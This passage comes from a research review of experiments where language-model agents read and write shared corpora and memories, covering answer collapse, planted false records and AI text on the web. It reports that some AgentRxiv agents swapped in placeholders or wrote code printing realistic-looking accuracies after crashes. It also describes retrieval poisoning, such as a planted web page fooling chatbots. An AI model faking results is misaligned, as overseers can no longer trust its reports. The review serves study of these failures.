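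- **Sharing or extra effort.** Four sharing agents also beat the best of four agents working separately, on all three problems tested. This is the best evidence for sharing, but the two sides probably didn't make equal numbers of attempts. The sharing agents reached their best program after 596 submissions, while a single agent reached its own after 56, which would be about 224 for four.

On the processor problem, 36% of submissions started from another agent's code. Of these, 17% set a new record, compared with 9% of all submissions. Agents probably chose to build on the leading solutions, which made records easier to set, so the higher rate doesn't show how much sharing contributed.

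### Laboratories that read each other's reports

In *AgentRxiv*, Schmidgall and Moor (2025) simulated research laboratories that posted their reports to a common server. In each laboratory, a team of agents read earlier work, planned and ran an experiment, and wrote it up. The agents had to find better ways of prompting GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, to solve the 500 mathematics problems in the MATH-500 test. Each laboratory produced forty reports, and before each one it read five earlier agent reports and five papers from the public literature.

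GPT-4o mini solved 70.2% of the problems with a plain prompt. The best method from a laboratory that could read its earlier reports reached 78.2%. Without those reports, accuracy nearly stopped improving after about ten papers, at no more than 73.8%. When three laboratories shared a server, their best method reached 79.8%, solving eight more of the 500 problems than the single laboratory's best, but they wrote three times as many reports at three times the cost.

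All these figures are somewhat inflated, because each is the best of at least forty results on the same problems the laboratories were trying to improve on. The laboratory without access had the same advantage, so the 4.4-point gap between the two is more informative than the total gain of eight points. The winning method wasn't just lucky, since it also raised GPT-4o mini's score on a medical exam from 74.9% to 81.6%. But it added an average of only one point on MATH-500 itself across five models.

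Some of the reports contained invented results. When an experiment crashed, the agent that repaired the code sometimes replaced the core of the method with a placeholder, or wrote code that printed realistic-looking accuracies. Schmidgall and Moor had people check the code and output before reporting any accuracy. They describe this as a check on their published figures, not on what entered the server, where each report became available as soon as a laboratory uploaded it.

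False reports may therefore have stayed in circulation while the results improved. This could happen because every laboratory ran a new experiment after reading. A false report could waste an experiment, but it couldn't make the next method solve more problems. CORAL let bad work in too, since its folder includes failed attempts, labelled with their scores. In both projects, the check applied mostly to what agents did with the corpus, and much less to what entered it.

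### Stored lessons that bring errors back

Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, studied whether agents should store only records of what they did in their own tasks and how each task ended, or also the rules they draw from those records. Each agent reads only its own memory, so the agents read and write in a loop but don't share a corpus.

An agent can relearn a wrong rule after someone deletes it. In an invented example, an agent finds a clean mug in a cabinet and stores the rule "look for mugs in cabinets first". It follows the rule in later tasks, so its records fill up with cabinet searches. If someone deletes the rule and the agent draws new lessons from those records, it may write the same rule again. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou call this *error reproduction*.

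Their alternative, Anti-Persistence, keeps the records and outcomes but never stores a rule. For each new task, the agent retrieves up to five records of similar tasks. It then either reads them directly or has the model turn them into temporary advice: actions to imitate, an overall plan, or mistakes to avoid. A selection rule picks among these options according to how well each has worked on similar tasks. After the task, the agent discards the advice.

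The experiments tested three open-weight models on household tasks, online shopping and school science, all simulated in text. After ten rounds of practice with fifty tasks each, the agents attempted new tasks with their memories frozen. The table gives the average success rate across the nine combinations of model and task type.

| What the agent keeps | Success on new tasks |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 41% |
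| Rules only | 49.0% |
| Records and rules | 49.3% |
| Records only | 53.5% |
| Records, with temporary advice (Anti-Persistence) | 59.9% |

Despite the paper's title, every kind of memory beat having none on average. What made agents worse was adding stored rules to the records.

Anti-Persistence differs from the other designs in several ways, so a narrower test is more useful. This test compared two versions that both wrote advice for the current task, but one then discarded the advice while the other stored it for later. The version that discarded it did better in all four settings. On household tasks with Llama-4-Scout, the weakest of the three models there, the success rate was 54.7% when the advice was discarded and 26.7% when it was stored. With Qwen3-Coder-Next, the rates were 96.0% and 92.7%.

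This is good evidence that storing the rules did harm, but weaker evidence that it did so by reproducing errors. In most of the six settings, rules descended from harmful-looking rules were more likely to look harmful themselves. But a rule counted as harmful-looking if the agent succeeded less often on tasks where it retrieved the rule, which could also happen if those tasks were harder. Clutter, or rules applied in the wrong place, could also have lowered the success rate without reproducing any errors.

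### What the check has to cover

The simulated environment determined whether each of these tasks succeeded, but stored rules still did not help. An external check is therefore not enough to separate gain from decay. The environment checked only whether the agent completed the task, not whether the lesson it drew was right, and an agent can find the mug despite a bad rule.

The notes in *CORAL* are also unchecked inferences, but removing them made the results worse. One likely reason is that CORAL's agents stay on a single problem. If a note about the processor is wrong, the next submission that relies on it will probably score badly. But a rule from one household task has to hold in a different house with a different goal, where a failure could have many causes.

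Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025) ran the best test of checking itself in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*. They kept the agents, tasks and starting memory the same and varied which new records were added to memory. One agent answered questions about hospital records by writing code, one predicted a car's path, and one classified network attacks. All three used GPT-4o mini in the main experiments.

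| Which new records enter | Hospital questions | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (fixed memory) | 16.9% | 40.5% | 60.3% |
| All | 13.0% | 32.5% | 60.0% |
| Those that a language model approves | 31.4% | 37.0% | 60.7% |
| Those that match the known answer | 38.9% | 50.9% | 63.3% |

Admitting every record left the agents worse off than learning nothing, though only barely on network attacks. Admitting only records that matched the known answer made all three better. Both results come from one study and fit what the explanation predicts.

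Xiong and colleagues trace the decline to copying. When a new task closely resembled a stored one, the agent's output tended to resemble the stored output, including its mistakes. To measure the effect of this copying in the driving task, they replaced the stored outputs with correct ones as the agent retrieved them. The gap between this version and the ordinary one widened over time when the memory admitted every output or only those the model approved, but it closed when outputs were checked against the known answers.

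The model's approval was a much weaker check. It helped a lot on the hospital questions, even though most of the roughly 1,780 new records it admitted were probably wrong, since the agent's accuracy implies only about 750 correct answers in total. On driving, the agent did worse with this check than with the fixed memory. Letting the model also decide which old records to delete did more damage. On network attacks, this lowered accuracy from 60.7% to 53.1%, well below the fixed memory, whereas deleting records based on known answers raised accuracy from 63.3% to 67.7%.

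Real agents rarely have the known answers, but they often have partial evidence of whether they succeeded. *MemGuard* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) used a model to judge each finished task from evidence the agent could see, such as error messages and the output of public tests. Removing this check at admission to memory lowered success by 2.7 to 5.6 points on four benchmarks of programming, command-line and web tasks, but the agents still did better than agents with no memory. The memory still merged duplicates and resolved conflicts between records, which may have limited the damage from unchecked records.

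How clean such a check keeps a memory depends on how hard the tasks are. If the agent succeeds on a share *p* of tasks, and the check accepts a share *s* of the successes and a share *e* of the failures, the sound share of the admitted records is

*ps* / (*ps* + (1 − *p*)*e*).

Wang, Dong and colleagues compared the check's judgements with the benchmarks' own results and found that it had accepted 9.3% of failures and, based on their accuracy figure, roughly 85% of successes. If the agent succeeds on half of its tasks, about 90% of the records admitted to memory come from real successes. If it succeeds on a tenth, only about half do. The check therefore leaves a larger share of failures in memory on harder tasks, where the agent most needs help.

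A faulty scoring program can also reward bad work. Qu and colleagues found and fixed faults in the scoring programs for four of their five computer-systems problems. One program gave positive scores to transaction schedules that broke the ordering rules. If that fault had remained, an agent could have raised its score with an invalid schedule, and the other three agents could have copied the trick from the shared folder.

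The check also has to come from outside the corpus, unlike the majority gate in the Baldrix store, which protected whichever claim already had the most support.

### Why the gains and losses are hard to compare

CORAL and AgentRxiv differ from the simulations that ended in answer collapse or a false majority in almost every respect, not just the score, so comparing them can't show that the score explains the better results. For example, agents in the two successful projects could run experiments and so produce information that was in no document, while Druck and Smith's models could only rewrite what they had read.

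The studies also measure different things. CORAL and AgentRxiv report the best result so far, which can't go down. Of the 596 submissions by CORAL's four agents, about 540 set no record, and a large share of AgentRxiv's experiments failed completely. A corpus could fill up with poor work while the best score kept rising. The collapse simulations measure typical answers or the state of the corpus, so they would show a decline. It is unknown whether CORAL's or AgentRxiv's corpus improved by those measures.

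The lack of a score does not guarantee decay either. In *AGENTSENSUS* (Pan, 2026), characters in simulated stories shared a merged memory, and model judges rated the results about as highly as those from other memory designs.

Experimenters could isolate the effect of checking by giving several agents a shared corpus and a set of problems that a program can score. In one version, each record would carry its true score. In the others, the scores would be missing or shuffled among the records, and the agents would be unable to run the scoring program. For the agents, a problem without a score is much like an open-ended question, but the experimenters could still measure the quality of the answers.

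One more version would admit only the records that pass, and another would admit a random selection of the same size. Xiong and colleagues' comparison lacks the random version, and their filters also made the memory smaller, which might help by itself. Periodically, new agents would read a frozen copy of each corpus and attempt problems that no record covers. The experimenters would compare average success instead of the best result. Running each version again with private memories would show whether sharing spreads good methods faster than it spreads mistakes.

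## Which design choices decide the result?

Any two of these simulations differ in many ways, so comparing their results can't show which difference matters. Better evidence comes from the few tests in which experimenters changed only one setting. The largest effects so far come from how the model finds its documents and what the question is about. Other settings, such as temperature and the mix of models, have almost never been tested directly in simulations where agents read from the corpus they write to.

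### How the model finds its documents

In the main Baldrix runs, the model reads eight records drawn at random. Chen and colleagues repeated the experiment with MiniLM, a small embedding model that ranks records by their similarity to the question. Ranking cut the capture rate from 53% to 3% in a store that started with one false record out of ten, although they had expected it to make capture more likely. In a store that started with nine false records, it raised the rate from 93% to 100%.

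The test also included shorter reading lists and a version that removed duplicates. Every store held 90 extra records on other subjects for the search to exclude.

| What the model reads | Captured, 1 of 10 false at start | Captured, 9 of 10 false at start |
|---|---|---|
| Eight random records | 53% | 93% |
| Four random records | 23% | 93% |
| Two random records | 40% | 93% |
| One random record | 0% | 100% |
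| Eight ranked records, company's records only | 0% | 100% |
| Eight ranked records, whole store | 3% | 100% |
| Ranked records, one per distinct answer | 90% | 83% |

Each rate appears to come from 30 runs (three models on ten topics), so a single run moves it by about three points.

Ranking has this effect because it keeps returning the same records. In a trial, it returned the same eight at all 59 steps, while random draws never repeated a set from one step to the next. The model keeps reading those eight records, so it keeps giving whichever figure most of them contain, true or false, however large the store becomes. With random draws, a run can move away from its starting majority, from true to false or from false to true.

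The ranker also can't identify the correct figure, because the question contains no figure to compare the records with. The same was true of BM25 in the last test of such a store. MiniLM's scores for the true and false records differed by at most 0.005, and a method that compares three-character sequences, which can detect a changed digit, gave them identical scores. A ranker might do better or worse with a false page that uses different words from the true one.

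Chen and colleagues suspected that capture depends on how much the retrieved evidence varies between steps. To test this, they fixed zero, two, four, six or all eight of the places and filled the rest at random. The capture rate in mostly true stores was 45%, 35%, 15%, 20% and 0%, respectively. The 45% differs from the 53% above because this test used only two models. They had required the rate to fall with each increase in fixed places, so they count the explanation as refuted, although the only exception, the rise between four and six places, is a difference of a single run in twenty.

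The result for one random record is also a problem for this explanation. When the model reads only one record, the false share of what it reads is either 0% or 100%, yet the capture rates are as extreme as with ranking. The model probably just repeats the record it sees. Under this neutral copying, a claim that starts in one of ten records ends up with a majority only about 0.2% of the time. Ranking eight records and drawing one at random can therefore give the same capture rates for different reasons.

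Removing duplicates had the opposite effect to plain ranking. With one record per distinct answer, a lone false record has the same weight as nine true ones, and the capture rate in mostly true stores rose to 90%. Off-topic records also took about 60% of the places, which may have contributed. Even so, the result is a reason for caution about removing duplicates, which people suggest as a remedy for answer collapse. Ten similar lists of streamers may be redundant, but the number of independent records that give the same revenue figure is useful evidence.

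The retriever also determines how much model-written text gets read, and adding a reranker can raise or lower that share. In the first round on WebQ in *Spiral of Silence*, adding the reranker MonoT5 to BM25 raised the share of model-written text in the top five results from 20% to 56%, while adding UPR to BGE-Base lowered it from 84% to 69%.

### What the documents look like

Druck and Smith ran 68 experiments while developing their method. They found that several settings made answers collapse faster. They left those settings out of the final design and don't report how large the effects were.

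Collapse was faster and more likely when the search tool cut pages into larger chunks. A self-authored article answers the question directly, and a large chunk can hold its entire list instead of only a few entries. Druck and Smith take this result as support for their view that the articles are influential partly because they give a complete answer. Larger chunks may also have given the model more text in total, since it normally reads ten chunks regardless of their size.

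Short answers also led to quick collapse, probably because two short answers have fewer places to differ. GPT-5.1 tended to write short articles in early trials, so Druck and Smith changed the prompt until the articles were about as long as the original pages.

Using the model's raw answers as sources, without rewriting them as articles, also led to faster and more frequent collapse. Druck and Smith thought this setup was unfair because the raw answers looked so different from the original pages. Smaller models also collapsed sooner in some cases.

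These choices make the published collapse rates more credible, since a less careful design would probably have produced higher ones. The rates could still be lower with prompts designed to prevent collapse, which Druck and Smith did not try.

### What enters the corpus and what leaves it

The effect of deleting old documents is harder to isolate. On the same 101 "best of" questions, GPT-5.2 Chat's answers collapsed in 88% of runs under both replacement designs and in 77% under Search, which keeps the original pages. This 11-point gap cannot be attributed to deletion alone, because the designs differ in at least two other ways. In the replacement designs, a model first picks out the relevant parts of each page, whereas Search splits the full page into pieces and the search tool selects among them. Search also runs for up to thirty rounds instead of ten or twenty.

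A rule about what may enter the corpus affects how fast the corpus grows as well as what it contains. *Bidirectional RAG* (2025) describes a system that stores an answer only if it passes checks for factual grounding, source attribution and novelty. The corpus grew 72% less than when the system stored every answer. At that rate, ten rounds with the checks add about as much text as three rounds without them. Comparing the two versions round by round would therefore make almost any strict filter look protective, even one that picked answers at random. It would be fairer to compare them after each has added the same number of documents.

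No experiment seems to have run the same material both as a closed loop and as staged contamination. Liu's experiment comes closest to measuring the effect of closing the loop. Returning earlier articles to the corpus made only a small difference, but the effect could not have been much larger because outside sources kept supplying the false claim either way.

### Models, temperature and questions

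The choice of topic can affect the result far more than the choice of model. In the 220 main Baldrix runs, differences between seeds, each with its own topic, accounted for 58% of the variation in the final false share, while differences between the five models accounted for 6%. Each model had its own store, so this comparison doesn't show what happens when different models share one.

Druck and Smith set the temperature to 1.0, Chen and colleagues set it to zero, and neither team reports varying it. The right setting depends on the retriever. If the temperature is zero and the search tool always returns the same pages, ten answers to one question will be almost identical in the first round. The same-answer rate would then show a collapse before any self-authored text had entered the corpus. An experiment that measures variety needs some randomness in either the retrieval or the writing.

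The subject matter of the records has a large effect on the result. In the test where nine false records gave three different false values, Chen and colleagues also ran a version about real capital cities. With the same five models, 87% to 97% of runs on invented revenue figures ended in capture, but only 7% of runs on capitals did. The models' knowledge of geography probably protected them, as it did to some extent in the Wikidata runs.

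### What the starting documents already contain

Many of the web pages that started Druck and Smith's loops were already AI-written. Druck and Smith argue that this makes their results conservative, because any self-authored text among the starting pages would reduce the contrast with the articles they added. Their argument is reasonable for the change from the first round to the last and for the gap in citation rates.

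The effect on the final collapse rate is less clear. If several starting pages already contain ChatGPT's usual list, the answers have less variety to lose and may converge sooner. The raw data are public, so anyone could check whether questions with mostly AI-written starting pages collapsed more often.

The choice of baseline also affects how large a decline looks. In *Spiral of Silence*, Chen and colleagues measured the long-term fall in retrieval accuracy from the first round, when the corpus already contained model-written documents. Adding those documents to the human-only corpus had raised top-five accuracy on TriviaQA from 71% to 83%, averaged over the ten retrieval set-ups. A later fall of 12 points on TriviaQA would look like a large loss from round one, even though it would only return accuracy to its level with the human-only corpus.

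### Why more runs may add little information

In the Baldrix experiment, each seed determines the company, its true revenue and the planted false figure. Chen and colleagues run all five models on each seed. The five results are not independent, because if one model easily accepts a false figure, the other four may too.

The usual correction for this is the design effect,

1 + (*m* − 1)ρ,

where *m* is the number of models per seed and ρ is the correlation between runs that share a seed. In one of the early-grounding experiments, *m* was 5 and ρ was about 0.69, which gives 3.75. The 45 runs on nine seeds therefore had about as much information as 12 independent runs. If the experimenters had added five more models on the same nine seeds, they would have doubled the cost and gained almost nothing.

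Three seeds were too few to reveal this problem. In that experiment, the seed accounted for 2% of the variation with three seeds and 69% with nine. All five models ended with a high false share on four of the nine topics and a low one on the other five.

Small samples also gave a misleading baseline. The tests of gates and source marks used a control group with three seeds, in which gemma-3-27b had no captures. When Chen and colleagues repeated the same set-up with 44 new seeds, its capture rate was 68%. The rate rose from 33% to 70% for granite-4.1-8b and from 33% to 73% for phi-4. Gemma-3-27b looked safest in the first results, but most of its advantage disappeared with more seeds.

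Chance alone can produce large errors when a study runs only a few seeds. If each run has two possible outcomes, a capture rate from three seeds has a standard error of up to 29 percentage points, and one from seven seeds has a standard error of up to 19. Chen and colleagues calculate that reliably detecting a 30-point difference between two models takes about 44 seeds per model, and detecting a 20-point difference takes about 98.

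Comparing two treatments on the same seeds needs far fewer runs, because a topic's difficulty affects both treatments and largely cancels out. In the grounding experiments with 44 seeds, the design effect was about 3.6 for the false share itself but only 1.1 to 1.5 for the difference between early and late grounding. The finding that early grounding works better is therefore more dependable than any individual rate. Similarly, replacing the three-seed control with the 44-seed one did not reverse any of the team's verdicts on the interventions they could recheck.

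Running many questions once each, as Druck and Smith did, is a better use of money for estimating an overall rate than running a few questions with many models.

### When an average describes almost no run

Only 8.2% of the 220 main Baldrix runs ended with a false share within 0.10 of the mean. The median was 0.98, and 68.2% of runs ended within 0.10 of it. Even the best single value, 0.89, is within 0.10 of the final share in only 74.5% of runs.

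The median does better here because most runs ended in capture, so it falls inside the larger group. It fails when the groups are the same size. Of the 20 runs in which gemma-3-27b started with one false record, ten ended in each group. The mean was 0.46 and the median 0.44, but no run finished between 0.31 and 0.51. For a process like this, the share of runs in each group and the average within each group are much more useful than a single mean or median.

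The same problem can affect measures of variety. In one of Druck and Smith's large Search experiments, the average same-answer rate rose from 22% to 89%. Nearly every question could have reached about 89%, or most could have reached 100% while the rest hardly changed. Their separate count of collapsed questions shows that most runs reached 100%.

### Who or what does the scoring

In *Spiral of Silence*, retrieval accuracy fell by a fifth while exact match stayed level, so reporting only one of them would have given a very different impression. Exact match can also rise just because answers get longer, since a longer answer is more likely to include the right words.

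Model judges can recognise a correct answer that is worded differently, but they may give higher scores to text like their own. Yu and colleagues tried to reduce this risk by using a stronger model as the judge, but both models were from the GPT-5 family and may still share some errors.

Druck and Smith used GPT-5.2 both to write many of the answers and to score them. For "best of" questions, it extracted the names in each answer and grouped different names for the same thing. If it missed a name, two matching lists would look different, which would hide a collapse. To catch missed names, Druck and Smith also searched every answer for names found elsewhere in the run. Grouping two different things under one name would make different lists look alike and exaggerate a collapse. For advice questions, they don't report how often people's judgments of what counts as a paraphrase match GPT-5.2's.

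### One attempt or eight

A score from a single attempt can understate how much true information a store holds. Chen and colleagues built stores with a set share of false records and asked each question eight times, with a new random draw each time. When 90% of the records were false, four of the models gave the true figure in 13% to 23% of single attempts, but gave it at least once in eight attempts for 63% to 75% of the topics. The 38-point gap in the section on rare facts is the average over all stores in which at least half the records were false.

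They describe a single-attempt score as a product,

score = *C* × *s*,

where *C* is the share of questions that the agent can answer correctly at least some of the time, and *s* is how often it does so on those questions. For granite-4.1-8b, *C* was about 0.75 and *s* about 0.25, which gives a score of 0.19. If *s* falls and *C* doesn't, the score drops even though the agent can still reach the same information.

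The gap is less surprising than it looks, because an agent that was right 19% of the time on every topic would be right at least once in eight attempts 81% of the time. But the user can't tell which of the eight answers is correct, and taking the most common one would usually select the falsehood. The agent is therefore much less useful, even though the information is still there.

An append-only store also guarantees part of the conclusion, because it can't lose a record. If a store deletes records, a falling score could mean lost information, less consistent answers or both.

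The gap would also shrink in a large captured store. If only one of 160 records is true, there is a 34% chance that at least one of eight attempts includes it, and even then the model would usually repeat the false figure. At the copying rates measured in the main runs, the chance of at least one correct answer in eight attempts would be about 3% to 5%. A small gap therefore doesn't prove that the information is lost, although a large gap does show that it can still be recovered.

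Keeping the raw answers makes scoring mistakes easier to fix. A wrong field name in Chen and colleagues' code at first gave a gap of zero instead of 38.3 points. They had stored every answer as text, so they could correct the analysis without rerunning the experiment.

### A checklist, applied to one study

The questions below cover the design choices that can change a result most. Judged by them, *RAG Collapse* supports its finding that a model's answers often collapse when it keeps reading articles based on those answers. It gives much less reason to expect the same 79.6% rate with a different search tool or source of AI text.

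| Question | Answer for *RAG Collapse* |
|---|---|
| Did the experimenters try more than one retriever? | They report only one search tool, in the Search design. They tried several chunk sizes, which changed the rate of collapse. |
| How fast do new documents arrive, and do old ones leave? | Search and Replace One add one article per round. Collapse was common whether or not the original pages stayed. |
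| Who wrote the new documents? | The same model, from its own answer to the same question. There is no comparison with articles by another model. |
| Is there a control without feedback? | Yes, and its answers did not collapse. |
| What was in the starting documents? | Real web pages, many of them already AI-written. |
| How many independent cases are there? | At most 1,019 questions. The 1,528 simulations include some questions more than once. |
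| Does the summary fit the outcome? | Yes. It gives the share of questions that had collapsed at the start and at the end. |
| Who scored the answers, and can others check? | GPT-5.2 did, with no published comparison with human judges. The raw data are public. |

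## How well do the simulations predict the open web?

Experimenters decide how much AI-written text enters a simulated corpus, how often models read it and what else changes in the meantime, but on the web researchers have to measure these things. They now have good estimates of how much text is AI-written and some evidence of how often chatbots cite it. But nobody seems to have measured how often a chatbot reads a page made from its own earlier answer to the same question. This feedback drives answer collapse in Druck and Smith's simulations.

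### How much of the web is AI-written

Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) give the broadest estimate of AI text on the web in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*. They sampled 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, covering January 2019 to August 2026. They estimated how often their AI-text detector raised false alarms and how often it missed AI text, then corrected its count for both. Pages from before 2022 helped them estimate false alarms, because almost any AI flag on such a page must be wrong. They estimate that 24% of pages contained AI-written or AI-edited text in August 2026. The share grew by 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that.

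Other studies counted different things. For *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, Pew Research Center ran one detector on 10,000 English-language pages from each of 49 crawls. *DeGenTWeb* (He and Govindan, 2026) classifies whole websites and counts only those where AI wrote most of the prose. Graphite's *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans* covers 55,400 English lists and articles, sorted by publication date. Ahrefs' *74% of New Webpages Include AI Content (Study of 900k Pages)* (2025) uses the loosest definition, counting any new page with some AI text.

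| Study | What it counts | Date | AI share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visokay and colleagues | All pages with enough text, any language | August 2026 | 24% |
| Pew Research Center | English-language pages | July 2026 | 10% |
| Pew Research Center | English-language pages dated after ChatGPT's release | July 2026 | 35% |
| He and Govindan | English-language websites first seen that year, mostly AI-written | January to July 2026 | 20.9% |
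| Graphite | New English articles and lists, primarily AI-written | January to March 2026 | 49.9% |
| Ahrefs | New pages with any AI text | April 2025 | 74.2% |

Different definitions explain much, but not all, of this range. Visokay and colleagues estimate 32.8% for English-only pages, about three times Pew Research Center's figure, although both teams used the same archive and main detector. Several differences in method could explain the gap. Visokay and colleagues left out pages with fewer than 500 characters of main text and adjusted for AI text that detectors miss. Pew used all the text on each page, so menus and other standard text may have hidden signs of AI writing.

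Measured detector error also depends on how researchers test for it. Graphite used three detectors, which wrongly flagged 1.4% to 1.8% of articles from before ChatGPT and missed, on average, less than 2% of freshly generated ones. Errors that small would move a 50% AI share by about one point. But *Synthetic Sources?* (Allaham and Diakopoulos, 2026) tested two of the same detectors on 105 articles from sites that journalists had described as AI-written, and each missed about 30%. Some of those articles may have had human authors, so the true miss rate could be lower.

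Newer models make detection even harder. In September 2026, He and Govindan made 67 websites with an updated AI site builder, and the open-source detector behind their main results identified none of them as AI-generated. A commercial detector identified them all, but would have cost over 300 times as much to run on the full sample.

These measurements also show that a forecast people were still quoting in 2024, that up to 90% of online content could be synthetic by 2026, was far too high for text on web pages. Axios' *AI writing hasn't overwhelmed the web yet* (2025) traces the forecast to a 2022 report by Europol, the EU's police agency. Even among new articles, the synthetic share is about half, and at a rise of 8.1 points a year, the share of all pages wouldn't reach 90% until about 2034. The studies don't cover images or video, so they can't test the forecast for those.

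The simulations quickly pass the web's current share of AI-written text. If a pool starts with ten human-written pages and gains one AI-written article per round, the AI share reaches 23% after three rounds. Wang and colleagues' Bitcoin store reaches that share after two. Most rounds therefore simulate a web with much more AI text than the real one has on average. However, the pages a chatbot finds for a particular question may matter more than the average, and for some questions those pages are already close to half AI-written.

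### What chatbots cite

GPTZero classified 38.9% of the pages that ChatGPT cited for Druck and Smith's questions as AI-written in January 2026, and 42.7% in June. The share rose from 41.1% to 45.8% for "best of" questions and from 20.6% to 27.5% for advice questions. The overall figures have a margin of error of about one percentage point, which covers sampling error but not the detector's mistakes.

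Allaham and Diakopoulos, who have no connection to Graphite, found much less AI-written text. They put 712 questions about politics, health and the environment to four chatbots and collected 26,266 cited pages. They extracted text from 19,154 of these, and the detector Pangram classed about 16% of those as AI-written. The rates were 27.8% for Copilot, 14.7% for Gemini, 9.4% for Perplexity and 7.3% for ChatGPT. The ChatGPT rate is probably too low, because its total appears to include pages with no extracted text. If they extracted text from the same proportion of ChatGPT's pages as of the whole sample, the corrected rate would be about 10%.

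The topics of the questions probably explain much of the gap between 10% and 42.7%. Government websites answer many questions about health and climate, and they accounted for a third of the citations to the 25 domains that the chatbots cited most. Questions about the best product draw on different sources. According to Search Engine Journal's *AI Search Is Eating Itself & The SEO Industry Is The Source*, Ahrefs examined more than 26,000 pages that ChatGPT had used as sources and found that nearly 44% were "best X" lists, including some from companies that had ranked themselves first. Druck and Smith's figure is therefore a reasonable guide to shopping questions but not to chatbot citations in general.

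It also seems to conflict with another claim by Graphite, which cites its own separate study as showing that AI-written articles "largely do not appear in Google and ChatGPT". Different questions, dates or definitions might explain the difference, but neither claim is settled.

Even an accurate citation rate wouldn't show how closely the web resembles the collapse simulations, because Druck and Smith can't tell which AI-written pages came from the answering model's own earlier answers. In their simulations, only articles of that kind drew many more citations than human-written pages. A web that is 43% AI-written might contain many such articles for a given question, or none.

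The simulations also assume that the model always reads documents before it answers and that someone always publishes the answer. Shopifreaks' *Google's AI Overviews now appear in 43% of searches* (2026) reports an estimate by the analytics company Similarweb that only 6.8% of ChatGPT queries on US desktop computers produced an answer with citations by May 2026, more than five times the share a year earlier. The share of answers that people publish as web pages is unknown, but it must be tiny, since most questions to a chatbot interest only the person asking.

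### Are answers becoming less varied?

In *What and Whose Knowledge?* (2025, later revised), Wright, Masud and colleagues studied 27 models from OpenAI, Google, Meta and Alibaba on 155 topics, such as nuclear weapons, the Berlin Wall and K-pop. They found that newer models made a wider range of claims than older ones in most model families. If AI text were already narrowing what models can say, we might expect that range to shrink.

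They prompted each model about every topic in 200 different ways, split the responses into single claims and grouped the claims that meant the same thing. This gave 70 million claims. They measured variety with the Hill–Shannon diversity,

*D* = exp(−Σ *p*ᵢ ln *p*ᵢ),

where *p*ᵢ is the share of claims in group *i*. If a model makes four claims equally often, *D* is 4. If it makes one of them 70% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time, *D* is about 2.6, because the output is only as varied as 2.6 equally common claims would be.

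Diversity rose from older to newer models in every family except Alibaba's Qwen, and Gemma 3 and GPT-5 gained the most. Smaller models were more diverse than larger ones. Giving the models web pages to read raised their diversity by about 70% over the average without them. But no model was as diverse as the top 40 Google results for the same topics. GPT-5, the best model, had an average diversity of 2,621, compared with 3,110 for search. Wright and colleagues consider this 18.7% gap a minimum.

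These results count against the idea that models have been getting steadily narrower as AI text spreads. They also expose a weakness in simulations with fixed weights, since real models change every few months and so far have mostly become more varied. They are much less informative about the reading loop itself, because Wright and colleagues never added the models' answers to the documents, and they chose well-documented topics, where such answers would compete with the most human text. They also varied the prompt, while Druck and Smith repeated one question, and a model could make more claims across 200 prompts and still give the same list of streamers every time someone asks for one.

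The search results came from a single day, 1 January 2026, so they can't show whether the web itself is becoming more uniform. Wright and colleagues warn that the benefit of reading web pages may depend on people continuing to write them.

Some evidence suggests that new websites are becoming more alike. The Decoder's *Researchers find AI text is making the internet more uniform* describes a study by researchers at Imperial College London, the Internet Archive and Stanford University. They sampled English-language websites for 33 months up to May 2025. By the end, about 35% of new sites were wholly or partly AI-written, and the range of meanings across sites had narrowed as AI text increased. The researchers found no significant evidence that the web had become less accurate, according to the abstract in FlowingData's *Estimating how much text on the internet is generated* (2026).

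The narrowing is in the direction the simulations predict, but it doesn't require a loop. If many people ask the same few models to write their pages, the pages will resemble each other even if no model ever reads them.

### Invented claims on the live web

A false web page can quickly reach a chatbot's answers. In February 2026, the BBC journalist Thomas Germain spent about twenty minutes writing a post on his own website called "The best tech journalists at eating hot dogs", which ranked him first and cited an invented championship in South Dakota. Search Engine Journal reported that ChatGPT and Google's AI Overviews were repeating the claim within 24 hours, but Claude was not. In Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, Germain said he had tried it after a tip that people were manipulating chatbots this way all over the internet.

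The test was easy. As Gizmodo's *You Can 'Hack' ChatGPT to Become the World's Best Anything* points out, hardly anyone had ever searched for the topic, so Germain's post had no competition. The test resembles the sandbox tests in which no other page contradicts the planted one. A false claim about the capital of France would have had to outrank many correct pages.

On 15 May 2026 Google updated its spam policies to mention attempts to manipulate AI answers in its search engine. Ticong (2026), in *Google AI Search Manipulation Sparks New Spam Crackdown*, linked the change to the BBC's test. But according to PPC Land's *Google spam policies now officially cover AI Overviews and AI Mode*, the update only clarified that existing rules also apply to AI answers. A rule against manipulation doesn't show that another test with an invented championship would fail.

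An earlier case is closer to the simulated loop because nobody planted the falsehood as a test. In September 2025 Lily Ray, who works in search marketing, asked Perplexity for the latest news in the field. Its answer described a Google update called "Perspective", which didn't exist, and cited two AI-written posts on marketing agencies' blogs. One AI system had generated a false claim, an agency had published it, and a second AI system had repeated it. It's unclear from the available account whether anyone then published Perplexity's answer, which would have completed another round.

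Grokipedia, an encyclopedia from Elon Musk's company xAI, could produce the same loop on a much larger scale. It opened on 27 October 2025 with 885,279 articles that the chatbot Grok had written or adapted, some of them copied from Wikipedia. Musk said Grok would research the rest of the internet and correct Wikipedia's articles. According to one entry, the father of the singer Feist died in May 2021, but the cited source was a magazine article from 2017. If other chatbots retrieve such a page, they may repeat the error with what looks like a source. However, Grokipedia had lost most of its visibility in Google by mid-February 2026, so systems that rely on Google's rankings were probably less likely to find it by then.

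These cases show that commercial systems can pick up a false or AI-written page without any retraining, but not how often this happens, because people tend to write about the tests that work.

### What the simulations leave out

People still write about half of new web articles by Graphite's count, and this should slow both the loss of human text and the narrowing of answers. This protection could weaken, because AI makes publishing cheap. He and Govindan compared how many new pages the Internet Archive recorded for established sites before and after ChatGPT's release. The typical site that had switched to AI text had 2.3 times as many new pages after the release as before, while the typical other site had 0.7 times as many.

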